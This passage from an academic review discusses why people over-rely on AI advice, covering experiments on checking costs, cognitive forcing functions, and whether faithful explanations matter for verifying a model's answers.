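If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking saves only 1 cent, and even the easy check is not worth the effort. Someone who wrongly believes the AI is that accurate would also see no point in checking, so over-trust can cause over-reliance. People can also over-rely on the AI without over-trusting it if they have no incentive to check, as may have happened with the people who received a fixed payment for estimating apartment prices.

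Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies, in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, because following a marked route was much easier than solving the maze. People over-relied more when the explanations were hard to use, and less when they could earn more for being right. These results show that over-reliance depends on the circumstances, but few professional tasks have answers as easy to check as a route through a maze.

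In a related theory, Fok and Weld propose that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They think most explanations fail because most tasks don't allow this. For instance, a list of important features can't confirm whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody can know that yet.

They also question whether following a wrong output is always a mistake. A person who accepts advice from an AI that is usually more accurate than they are is being reasonable, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Experiments that count every accepted error as over-reliance can make people look more careless than they are. Berger and colleagues mention a similar criticism, that some experiments give people so little information that even a perfectly rational person couldn't identify the right answer.

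People may not check an AI's answer even when checking is easy. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment never clicked on a source. The lawyers could have looked up the invented cases but didn't. Supporters of the cost-benefit account could reply that these people expected little benefit from checking. But if researchers inferred the costs and benefits from what people did, almost any result would fit the account. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly addressed this objection in their fifth study, where they used choices between effort and pay to measure separately how much people valued different explanations.

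Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One design made people decide for themselves first, another made them wait for the AI's suggestion, and the third showed the suggestion only if they asked. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, people liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people who enjoy such thought less are more likely to over-rely on AI.

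The result fits Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, in which the model's weights did no harm once people had made their own estimates. Asking people to think first does not make an explanation more faithful. It may also make them reject correct outputs, so researchers have to measure those rejections too.

### Checking an answer and checking a model

The maze experiments raise the question of whether faithfulness matters for checking an AI's answer. A user can check whether a marked route leads to the exit, regardless of how the AI found it. Similarly, if a language model says that 391 is not a prime number because 17 × 23 = 391, anyone can confirm this by multiplying, even if the model had memorised the answer and produced the calculation afterwards.

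Faithfulness matters more when the argument fails. Suppose the model instead writes that 391 is not prime because 13 × 31 = 391. The product is actually 403, but the answer is right. The error would be a good reason to doubt the answer if the model had relied on the calculation, but it reveals much less about how the model reached its answer if the explanation is unfaithful. A reader who rejects the answer because of the error may then be rejecting a correct one.

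*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's fact-checking verdicts. Separating the two is useful because a person can compare a claim with a reliable source without knowing how the model used that source. The thesis still treats faithfulness as essential, since an unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence or hide a fault in the model.

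Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose relying much more on verification, in which qualified experts test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes without making claims about what happens inside the system. They argue that explanations which approximate an opaque model can never be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would make the model transparent. Like the pigeonhole argument, this does not rule out partial explanations that are accurate about what they cover.

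Testing predictions against outcomes gives good evidence of a model's overall reliability, but it does not help someone who must decide before the outcome is known. A loan officer cannot check today whether an applicant will repay in three years. The officer can only judge whether the prediction is based on good reasons, and an unfaithful explanation would be misleading about those reasons. The law students who saw a bail model's real rules could reject it for using race without knowing whether any particular defendant would reoffend, but those who saw a false explanation could not, however carefully they checked it.
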